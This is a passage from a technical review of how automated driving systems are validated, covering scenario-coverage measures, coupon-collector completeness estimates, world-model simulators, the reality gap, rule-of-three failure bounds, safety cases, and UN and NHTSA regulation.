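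The result of 8 of 8 for approach angle means that each angle from 30° to 100°, in steps of 10°, was tested in at least one run. It doesn't show that the car met a cyclist at 30° while driving at 50 km/h, or that it can handle a cyclist approaching at 150°, which is outside the range.

Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the "critical" combinations, such as high speed with a low time to collision. This ratio is closer to what a tester needs, but they don't give the number of critical combinations. Their 1,024 runs could have tested at most 1,024 of them, so there are at most 1,177 in total, or 8% of the grid. Time to collision is a result of a run, so somebody has to decide which combinations are critical before running them.

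Even a perfect coverage score shows only what was tested, not how well the car drove. The autopilot had 127 collisions in these runs, about one for every eight runs.

### Roads, conflicts and rules on a list

ODD attributes are harder to cover than parameters because the tester can't always set them directly. To test a roundabout, for example, the tester needs a map that has one and a route that passes through it. Li and colleagues think random routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well, and recommend choosing the road layouts first and adding traffic afterwards. If 1 in 100 random routes included a roundabout, a tester would need about 300 routes for a 95% chance of testing at least one.

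Other lists come from crash research. SHRP2, the American driving study, has a taxonomy of 95 kinds of conflict, from running off the road to turning across another vehicle's path. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses this taxonomy to identify which conflicts a self-driving car has met. People label some video clips, and a large vision-language model learns from them and labels many more. A small model then learns to predict the labels from data the car's perception software has already computed.

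Labelling clips this way takes few resources, but if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the small model may miss the conflict too, and the count could leave out the clips that matter most. The taxonomy also describes the conflicts of human drivers, so it has no category for a car that brakes because of a traffic light printed on the back of a lorry, a mistake few people would make.

For rules, the natural measure of coverage is the share of rules whose "if" part came true in at least one run. Earlier work checked this in single scenes, whereas Saha and colleagues measure it over sequences of scenes. A sequence is needed to check whether a car stayed at a red light until it turned green, because a single scene can show only that the car is stopped there. One run per rule is still a low standard. In the table above, the run in which the car stops from 70 m is enough to cover the yellow-light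 rule, but the same car breaks that rule from 45 m.

Command coverage can also look complete after very few runs. With three commands and five decision points, three runs are enough to give each command once at each point, although the tree has 243 paths.

### Early experiments on situation coverage

Testers value coverage because they expect higher-coverage tests to find more faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) checked this for **situation coverage**, which counts the starting situations tested, with events developing from each start without a script. They built a simple simulated road network in which a car had to find a target without hitting anything. They described each situation by three distances, such as the one between the car's start and the target, and divided each distance into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216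 combinations, or cells.

One program generated 20,000 random maps, ran only those that filled an empty cell, and covered about 80% of the cells. Given the same computing time, a second program that ran every random map it made covered 36%. Both programs found all seven faults that the researchers had planted in the car's software. A map from the first program revealed 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for the second.

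In further runs with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault. But the experiment was unlikely to produce a clear difference, because Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, and about a third of the runs ended in an accident even with no planted fault. The results for the two faults that affected overtaking are more informative. The share of runs that revealed them was 16 percentage points higher for the first program, probably because its list included long journeys, on which the car overtakes more often. Coverage seems to help when the list includes something that triggers the fault.

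A later version used CARLA and a T-junction, where the tested car met one other vehicle. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, defined 12 ways for the two paths to conflict and eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction, with six levels each. Their program was more likely to pick the levels it had used least. It triggered about as many planted faults as random generation did, though Tahir and Alexander argue that it revealed more about the car's weaknesses in unusual conditions. Like the Scenario Coverage Index, it balanced each condition separately, not across the more than 20 million possible combinations.

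### Has every type of scenario turned up?

All the measures so far take the list as given, but Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask whether it is complete in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* They treat this question as a **coupon collector's problem**, named after people who buy packets of picture cards until they own the whole set.

Each observed scenario is a packet, and its type, such as a cut-in or an emergency stop, is the card. If a type makes up a share p of all scenarios and the observations are independent, the probability of not having seen it after n observations is

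(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A scenario type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per observation still has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100,000 observations. The tester needs about 300,000 observations to reduce that chance to 5%.

The full method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and count how often each occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability, and scale the others down to make room for it.
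3. Simulate random draws many times to find how many observations it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with a chosen certainty.
4. Stop collecting if the recordings already exceed that number and no new type has appeared.

Hauer and colleagues calculated that being 95% certain of seeing a hypothetical scenario type would take about 3,000 observations if its probability were 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 to 334,000 if it were 1 in 100,000. The number of known types made little difference, because the rarest type takes longest to appear.

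This needs far less driving than counting crashes. If each observation lasts 10 seconds, 300,000 observations take about 830 hours. However, a fleet would still often meet a scenario type that occurs once in 100,000 observations. At 10 seconds per scenario, that type occurs about once in 278 hours of driving, so 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet it about 36 times a day.

The calculation by Hauer and colleagues gives the probability of having seen a scenario type above the chosen frequency if it exists. They write that after enough observations there is, with 99% probability, no unseen type above that frequency, which is a different claim. The calculation also covers only one hypothetical type. If there were 1,000 types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, about 50 of them would still be unseen after 300,000 observations.

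Independence is also a strong assumption. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. Even with a complete list of scenario types, testers would still have to decide how thoroughly to test each one. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) notes that a class of scenarios usually contains infinitely many concrete ones.

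### Types that nobody has defined

The method works only if someone recognises a new scenario type when it appears. One of Hauer and colleagues' four examples uses six city scenario types that other researchers had defined by hand. Those researchers assigned all their data to the six types, so more driving could not have revealed a seventh. Broader types can also make a list complete after fewer observations, and a list whose only type was "driving" would need just one.

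One reply is to let software form the types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a neural network on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The network compresses a three-second clip of up to nine vehicles and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed number of patterns. They made three catalogues and applied the coupon calculation to each:

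| Categories in use | Observations needed if the unseen type has a probability of 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The network learned from 9,841 clips, so by the 1-in-1,000 figures the same recordings are complete with 64 categories and far from complete with 128. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, contrary to Hauer and colleagues. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because finer categories are also rarer, and rarity largely determines the result in both. One of Hauer and colleagues' examples needed about 46,000 observations in the 1-in-1,000 case because some of its known types were much rarer than 1 in 1,000.

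Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They also balanced the clips to make left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping about equally common, so the category frequencies don't match real motorway traffic. The network assigns every clip to its nearest pattern, so a strange scene can go unnoticed in an ordinary category unless someone checks how well it fits.

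Mühlenstädt and Bause's alternative makes it easier to spot some cases that fit no known pattern. They draw each scene as a graph, with road users as points and relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction" as lines. A program searches the graph for known patterns and counts the road users that belong to at least one. The tester can then examine the remaining road users to find gaps in the list of patterns. A neural network can also place similar graphs close together, so that unusual scenes stand out.

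Tags are another option. De Gelder and colleagues attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle", to more than 200,000 highD scenarios in ten categories. They then counted how often each tag occurred in each category, up to a required number n:

coverage = Σ min(n, count) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Coverage was 100% with n = 10. None of the 18 tags concerns weather, pedestrians or traffic lights, so the score doesn't measure coverage of them. Roßberg and colleagues object that tags can't reveal a kind of scenario nobody thought to tag.

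De Gelder and colleagues' second measure partly addresses this. It is the share of all recorded moments that fall into any category, which was only about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle fitted any category or there was no other vehicle at all. A tester can examine those moments to see what the categories miss. But the tester could also raise the score to 100% without learning anything, either by adding a category called "no vehicle ahead" or by using two categories as broad as "motorway" and "not motorway".

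Earlier work estimates the probability density of the scenario parameters and measures how much error remains in the estimate. Testers can use that error to judge whether more data would still change the estimate, for example of how closely other drivers cut in. The error never reaches zero, so coverage measured this way can't reach 100%, and the estimate includes only parameters that someone has chosen to record.

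Companies could also pool their recordings, which would help with the problem of flat country and mountains, but they would still need to turn the recorded situations into tests. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a recorded gap in traffic. One version of a system changes lanes into the gap too tightly, while a more cautious version doesn't change lanes at all, so the recording no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

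### Tests from generated worlds

Some simulators now use a **world model**, a neural network that generates the car's surroundings, often as video, and updates them as the car acts. A tester who asks for a rainy night with a pedestrian may get a dry afternoon with no pedestrian, in which case counting requested scenarios would overstate coverage.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, a method published in August, keep three separate counts. Requested coverage is what the tester asked for, realised coverage is what happened in the run, and valid coverage leaves out duplicates and faults of the simulator:

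valid coverage = requested items with valid evidence / requested items

They applied this accounting to DriveArena, a simulator with a world model, using two driving systems, two run lengths and six descriptions such as "fog at dawn with cyclists". Of 360 requested runs, 304 were fully realised and 56 only partly. Longer runs failed more often. For UniAD, one of the driving systems, only 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds were complete, and under one description the simulator produced files but the driving system never responded. A tester who counted requests would have reported those runs as tests of the car. The researchers didn't separately check whether the generated images looked realistic, so some of the 304 fully realised runs may contain unrealistic images.

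A second experiment shows how a high coverage score can reward useless tests. Cui and colleagues took 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator and classed 690 of them (57%) as artefacts. One possible cause of an artefact is an emergency stop where two pieces of the map don't connect. They then selected 100 events in different ways:

| Selection aims for | Coverage | Valid failures of the car | Artefacts or invalid events |
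|---|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov's mixture | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

The selection with the highest coverage consisted mostly of simulator faults. WM-Cov avoided these faults with little loss of coverage, but its score penalises them, so the zero in its row mainly shows that the penalty works once someone has identified the faults.

In a check of 141 events, reviewers agreed on every artefact but on the exact label in only 41% of cases, mainly because they disagreed about which failures were duplicates. This matters for WM-Cov's stopping rule, which ends testing when recent runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate has settled, and artefacts are rare. Testing can also stop finding new failures because the world model keeps generating similar scenes, even though real roads would produce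 different ones.

### How companies decide that coverage is enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. Participants described ways to add scenarios, such as mining road data and generating new combinations with AI, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

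In practice they combine several criteria. Some compare results with requirements set before the tests began, and some track coverage and performance figures. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear. Two described waiting until further driving produced no more surprises, and one of them uses mileage targets for each release stage. Time and money also limit how much they test.

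Nine interviews can't represent an industry, and the researchers recruited seven of the participants through existing contacts, so someone at another company may have a better method. But the published methods leave users to choose the number that determines the result. Hauer and colleagues take the frequency of the missing type as given and admit that it is hard to choose, de Gelder and colleagues leave suitable thresholds to future research, and WM-Cov's users set their own tolerances. A company that sets the frequency of the missing type at 1 in 1,000 can stop collecting after 3,000 observations, but at 1 in 100,000 it needs 300,000.

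## Whether passed simulations support a claim of safety

Suppose a company decides that it has tested enough. Its automated driving system (ADS) has passed 10,000 simulated runs of the yellow-light scenario, and the company concludes that the car is safe at traffic lights. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The scenarios represent what the car will meet on the road.
2. The test oracles detect the failures that matter.
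3. The simulator predicts how the real car would behave.
4. The deployed car runs the software that passed the tests.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable.

The passes don't establish any of these premises, so the company needs further evidence for each one. It can present that evidence in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The most that 10,000 passes can show

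Suppose for now that the scenarios, the oracle, the simulator and the software are all perfect. Let p be the probability that the car fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the car passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester rules out every value of p that would make this probability smaller than 5%. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

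p ≈ 3 / n

If a car passes 10,000 simulations of a late yellow light without failing, the rule of three puts its failure rate in them at no more than about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the car meets a late yellow light once every 100 miles, this allows one failure per 100 / 0.0003 ≈ 333,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers that distance in less than two days.

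The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the passes alone can't show that. A single failure in the 10,000 runs would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixed the fault, passing the same runs again wouldn't restore the 3/n limit, because the fix was made with those runs in mind. The developer would need 10,000 new runs without a failure.

### Scenarios chosen because they are hard

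The rule of three assumes that the tester sampled scenarios independently and in the proportions found in real traffic. A search program violates both assumptions because it makes new scenarios by altering the ones that came closest to failure.

Suppose a search makes 100 variants of each of 100 starting scenarios, and the variants are so alike that each group passes or fails together. If they all pass, the tester has 10,000 passes but only 100 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, or one failure per 3,300 miles instead of one per 333,000.

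A developer could reasonably argue that passing these scenarios should count for more because they are harder than ordinary traffic, but this applies only to the situations that the search explored. The search may have missed others in which the vehicle would fail. For example, LawBreaker ran 203 variations of one red-light scenario without finding a violation that existed.

Runs can also be dependent because they share a simulator. If the simulator draws yellow lights brighter than real ones, all 10,000 runs contain the same error, and another 10,000 won't reveal it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such results as independent evidence.

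To get from test results to a risk per mile, testers need **exposure weights**, which state how often each scenario occurs in real driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a calculation that, in simplified form, is

risk per mile = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Here is an example with invented figures, in which the car passed every run:

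| Scenario | Times per 1,000 miles | Runs | Highest failure rate (3/n) | Failures that cause serious injury | Highest number of serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late yellow light | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Another car cuts in | 50 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian steps out late | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 50% | 0.15 |

The pedestrian scenario is 500 times rarer than the cut-in, but the tests cannot rule out that it would cause just as many injuries. Running it 9,000 more times without a failure would lower the number of injuries that cannot be ruled out to 0.015. Without the weights, a tester might have used those runs on the more common cut-ins.

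As with importance sampling, the result is only as accurate as the estimates of real-world frequencies used to calculate it, and a scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the calculated risk.

### Failures that the oracle misses

An oracle that misses some failures weakens the limit. If it detects a share s of them, the rule of three applies only to the detected ones. This gives p × s ≤ 3/n, or

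p ≤ 3 / (s × n)

An oracle that detects half of all failures therefore doubles the limit, to 6 in 10,000. If an oracle can't detect one kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no number of passes is enough. For example, an oracle that checks only the signal provides no evidence about pedestrians.

Testers can estimate s by running the oracle on traces that people have already judged, but only for the kinds of failure those traces contain.

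### How sensors and motion differ in simulation

Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the **reality gap**. It can cause false confidence, when a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, leaving a danger undetected. It can also cause false alarms, when a car fails only in simulation, which waste engineers' time.

Both errors appeared in an experiment with a small indoor car that carried a camera and a depth sensor. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested the car in four ways: in a full simulation, as a real car with simulated sensor data, as a real car with simulated objects added to its real sensor data ("mixed reality"), and as a real car among real obstacles.

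They tested two driving systems. The modular system located obstacles with the depth sensor and then planned a path. The end-to-end system used a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and track | Failures in full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
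| Modular, obstacles on and just after a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same track and obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers put the obstacles on straight stretches of the same track, neither system failed in any of the four settings. The simulation was therefore right only when the obstacles were easy to avoid, but a tester would most want to rely on it when they are harder to avoid.

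To find out why the modular system failed in reality, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real runs, so perception errors had caused the failures, and the simulator's ideal sensor data had hidden those errors. The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images, which may explain why it failed with simulated ones. The simulation of the unfamiliar room probably left out the background details that caused the network's errors in the real room.

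The samples are small. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, there would still be about a 4% chance that all four failures occurred in the real runs. Tests of an indoor model car also can't show how often simulation gives wrong results for road vehicles. But the experiment shows that a system can pass in simulation and fail in reality, or the reverse, even when researchers build the simulation to match a particular car and room.

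The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Its turning radius was about 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car's was 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. The researchers suspect that the simulation was calibrated on right turns. A validation test that included only right turns would have missed most of this error.

### How other drivers react

The simulator also has to predict what other people will do. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, with another car one second (13.9 m) behind at the same speed, and it brakes at 8 m/s² for the yellow light. The front car stops in 12.1 m, so the driver behind has 26 m to stop.

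If the simulated driver reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes as hard as the car ahead, they need only 16 m to stop and avoid a collision. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 m and hits the car. The car's hard braking passes the test only because the simulated driver reacts faster and brakes harder than a real one.

Testers can compare the behavior of simulated drivers, including how long they take to brake, with recordings of real ones. However, an ADS that brakes harder than people usually do may provoke reactions from other drivers that don't appear in any recording.

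### When the same test gives different results

The same test, unchanged, can pass on one run in a simulator and fail on another. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially "flaky" in this way, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time among the causes.

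A single pass is weak evidence of safety when a scenario is flaky, meaning its result can change from run to run. If the car fails in 20% of runs, it passes a single run 80% of the time. The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each to run in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, one computer would take about three and a half years to run 10,000 scenarios 14 times each.

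Testers should not discard every flaky test as a simulator fault. A car that stops from 45 m in most runs but crosses on red when its camera image arrives slightly late may do the same on the road. Testers should report the share of runs that failed, then look for the cause.

Running each test in more than one simulator can reduce the effect of simulator faults. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search across two simulators that favours failures occurring in both. This helps filter out false alarms, but it is less useful against false confidence, because two simulators that both supply perfect sensor data will both miss a perception failure.

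### Checking the simulator against the track

To validate a simulator, testers run matching scenarios on a test track or public road and compare the verdicts. Suppose they do this for 200 scenarios:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 180 | 4 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 6 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 93% of scenarios, but the simulator passed 4 of the 10 scenarios that failed in reality. These false passes make up 2.2% of its passes, about 70 times the 0.03% limit that the company derived from 10,000 simulated passes.

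Even if physical tests confirmed all of 200 simulated passes, the rate of false passes could still be as high as 1.5% (3/200, by the rule of three). More simulated runs can't lower that bound. The company needs more physical tests, or a reason to believe that the simulator's errors are too small to change the verdicts.

A passed simulation can be better evidence of safety when the car passes by more than the simulation's likely error. If simulated and real stopping positions never differ by more than 0.5 m, a car that stops 5 m before the line in simulation will probably stop before it in reality, but one that stops only 0.2 m before it might not. This reasoning works for braking on a dry road, which engineers understand well, but an error in recognising a traffic light may have no comparable margin.

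A statistical method called control variates can also make estimates from physical tests more precise. The tester runs a few scenarios both physically and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. Comparing the two sets of simulated results shows whether the physically tested scenarios were easier or harder than average, and the tester corrects the physical average accordingly. If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.9, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its former value, so 200 track tests give about the same precision as 1,050 would without the correction. The method suits averages such as stopping distance. It helps less with rare failures, because a few hundred physical tests may not contain any.

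Many studies address this problem, but few trace how a simulation error affects the test result. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies, of which 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 37 tested a complete driving system, and 89 tested no driving function. Sixty-one combined at least two of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. More realistic images may not change what the car does, while a small timing error can change whether it stops before the line.

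### Software that changes after the test

Test results apply to one version of the software, and developers keep changing it. The faulty ADS in the search example ran the light from distances between 41.7 and 48.2 m because its braking was limited to 2 m/s². If the developer raises the limit to 2.5 m/s², the car can stop from 38.6 m, and the fault disappears.

Later, an update to the camera software delays recognition of the yellow light by 0.3 seconds. The car travels another 4.2 m before it decides whether to stop, so it stops only if it was at least 42.7 m away when the light changed. It now crosses on red if it was between 41.7 and 42.7 m away. The old test at 45 m still passes. A test of the planner alone would also pass at every distance, because that test doesn't use the camera.

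Repeating every test after every update would avoid this problem but may cost too much. The 2026 survey calls for methods that identify which results an update has made unreliable. Such methods seem easier to develop for a modular system than for a single neural network, because retraining a single network on roundabouts could also change how the car behaves at a yellow light.

A vehicle's operating conditions or hardware can change even if its software doesn't. A town may shorten its yellow lights from 4 seconds to 3, or the company may fit a new camera. A safety case therefore has to identify the software version, hardware and conditions it covers, and someone has to notice when any of them changes.

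### How much risk is acceptable

Scenario tests measure risk within a situation, such as the chance of a crash after a late yellow light. The public is more concerned with overall risk, such as deaths per mile. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calls these microscopic and macroscopic risk.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to measure the total directly. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

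3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Simulation makes the driving cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of passes needed to support a claim of safety. If 1 in 100 failures at a late yellow light killed someone, the company would need about 27,500 passes to support a claim that these failures cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Deaths at that rate from this one situation would use up the allowance for the whole journey.

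The company also has to decide what to compare the car with. ISO 21448 lists several principles. One, a "positive risk balance", requires the car to reduce risk overall, for example compared with human drivers. Another requires it to be at least as good as comparable existing systems. A new robotaxi that is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than existing robotaxis would meet the first principle but not the second.

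The standard illustrates the calculation with automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. The tester divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. With invented figures of 100 billion km and 50,000 collisions, this gives one collision per 2 million km. The system would have to drive 6 million km without braking unintentionally to show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once per 2 million km. With a safety factor of two, it would have to drive 12 million km.

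Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce test driving on real roads. They judged each approach by whether its effect can be quantified, what could make it invalid, which steps are missing from the argument, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The supplier Continental funded the work and would benefit from less test driving, so its interests are unlikely to explain the negative result.

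The review also describes a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much real-world driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 driver assistance. That amount may be practical, but it doesn't follow from the calculation, under which the higher levels of automation would need more test driving than is feasible.

### What the UN regulations ask for

The United Nations forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At the same session it adopted UN Regulation No. 185, a companion text for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The technical regulation belongs to a separate agreement, whose parties include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical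 Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin adopting all or part of the text but can decline if it gives written notice of the reason.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting after deployment than on a list of tests with fixed pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

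Auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and handling risks. The manufacturer must also show that its simulation tools are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. This addresses the reality gap more directly than a general requirement for realism, because an assessor could check whether a claimed pass falls outside those limits.

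In practice, a manufacturer could follow the framework that Op den Camp and de Gelder describe. It draws on SUNRISE, a European research project on safety assessment, and has five steps:

1. Work out the relevant test scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD) and the requirements.
2. Search several scenario databases for them through a common interface, which SUNRISE developed because each database has its own format and often covers only one region.
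3. Assign each scenario to simulation, a test track or the road.
4. Check the results against the requirements, and check whether the scenarios cover the ODD.
5. Monitor the vehicles after deployment.

The results then go into the safety case. The evidence it needs depends on the kind of requirement, as examples from the older UN regulation on lane keeping show:

| Requirement | Evidence in the safety case |
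|---|---|
| Keep a specified following distance | A table of all the tests, with each result and the value it had to meet |
| Cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable | Statistics on which situations are foreseeable, and an argument about which crashes a competent driver could prevent |
| Aim for stable movement within the lane, so as not to confuse others | A description of how the car behaves, with test reports that the authority can spot-check |

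The middle row is the hardest because the framework doesn't define how good a competent driver is. Op den Camp and de Gelder discuss a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges. So far, its proof of concept covers only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway. Extending the method to every scenario and to different national driving cultures would take a lot of work.

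Regulators are still settling how to apply the new texts. They may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has some requirements without matching assessments and some assessments without matching requirements. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the systems' behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

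People also disagree about how much to regulate each software version. In October, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system in which company procedures would cover training data, testing and model changes, without a new approval for every model update. Companies could then release safety fixes quickly, but an authority that approved only the procedures would depend on the company to notice when a fix creates a new fault, like the delayed camera in the example.

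### Performance standards in the United States

The American regulator, NHTSA, is trying to write standards with objective tests. On 30 July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency says these standards must meet the Vehicle Safety Act's strict objectivity requirements. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

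NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated vehicle has to be able to do, and tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. A test for the yellow light might specify the speed, the distance and the length of the yellow, and require the car to stop before the line. Any laboratory could then repeat the test and get a clear result. But the faulty ADS would pass a test set at 50 m and fail one set at 45 m, so the regulator would have to vary the distance without telling manufacturers the values in advance.

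NHTSA has not rejected safety cases, and it is updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The new guidance may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. In June, however, the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

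Deployment is going ahead before the standards are finished. In the July announcement, NHTSA also allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, under an exemption with additional oversight. If the consortium takes its full three years, that two-year period will end before the consortium finishes.

### For and against relying on a safety case

The best argument for a safety case is that no fixed set of tests can support the whole claim. A company that passes every official test has shown nothing about the scenarios that the tests omit, and it may have tuned its software to the ones they include. In a safety case, the company must explain how its results support its conclusion, so an auditor can ask for the track comparisons, the exposure data or the list of changes since the last test. A safety case also suits different designs, while a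 test written for a car with a detailed map might make no sense for one that drives by camera alone. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the UN draft's focus on performance instead of prescriptive requirements.

Critics can object that the company writes the argument, chooses the evidence and knows the system far better than the auditor does. People who set out to show that a car is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Two authorities could also read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions, since there is no agreed numerical standard. Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that OOIDA, a truckers' association, asked for "rigorous oversight, not assumptions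 or unverified assurances from industry". OOIDA was commenting on American policy in general, but a safety case that nobody outside the company can check is also an unverified assurance.

Requiring a fixed test can quickly keep a bad car off the road, because a car that runs a red light in a fair test has failed regardless of its safety case. Passing the test can't show that a car is good enough, which a safety case is at least meant to show. Regulators can require both. China told the UN working group that its national rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

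A safety case would also be easier to check if the company had to make predictions that could turn out wrong. ISO 21448 already calls for manufacturers to check after release whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Suppose a company predicts at most one red-light violation per 333,000 miles, and its fleet commits five in the first 333,000. If the prediction were right, the chance of five or more would be under 0.4%, so at least one of the safety case's premises is probably false. The regulator could then stop the cars until the company finds which one.

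Violations and crashes may be too rare to give such a warning early, so regulators are also looking for more frequent signs of danger. The European Commission tested some of these on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers from SHRP2, the American driving study. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, an ADS that follows at a generous distance but fails to recognise a red light could look safe on both measures until a collision occurs.

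## Failures that appeared after vehicles were deployed

Failures after deployment show what earlier tests missed. In the United States, the best records of these failures are recall reports, which a company files with the regulator, NHTSA, when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. Recalls of an automated driving system (ADS) are usually software updates. Most of the cases here involve Waymo, which runs one of the country's largest robotaxi fleets and so has more opportunities for failures on public roads.

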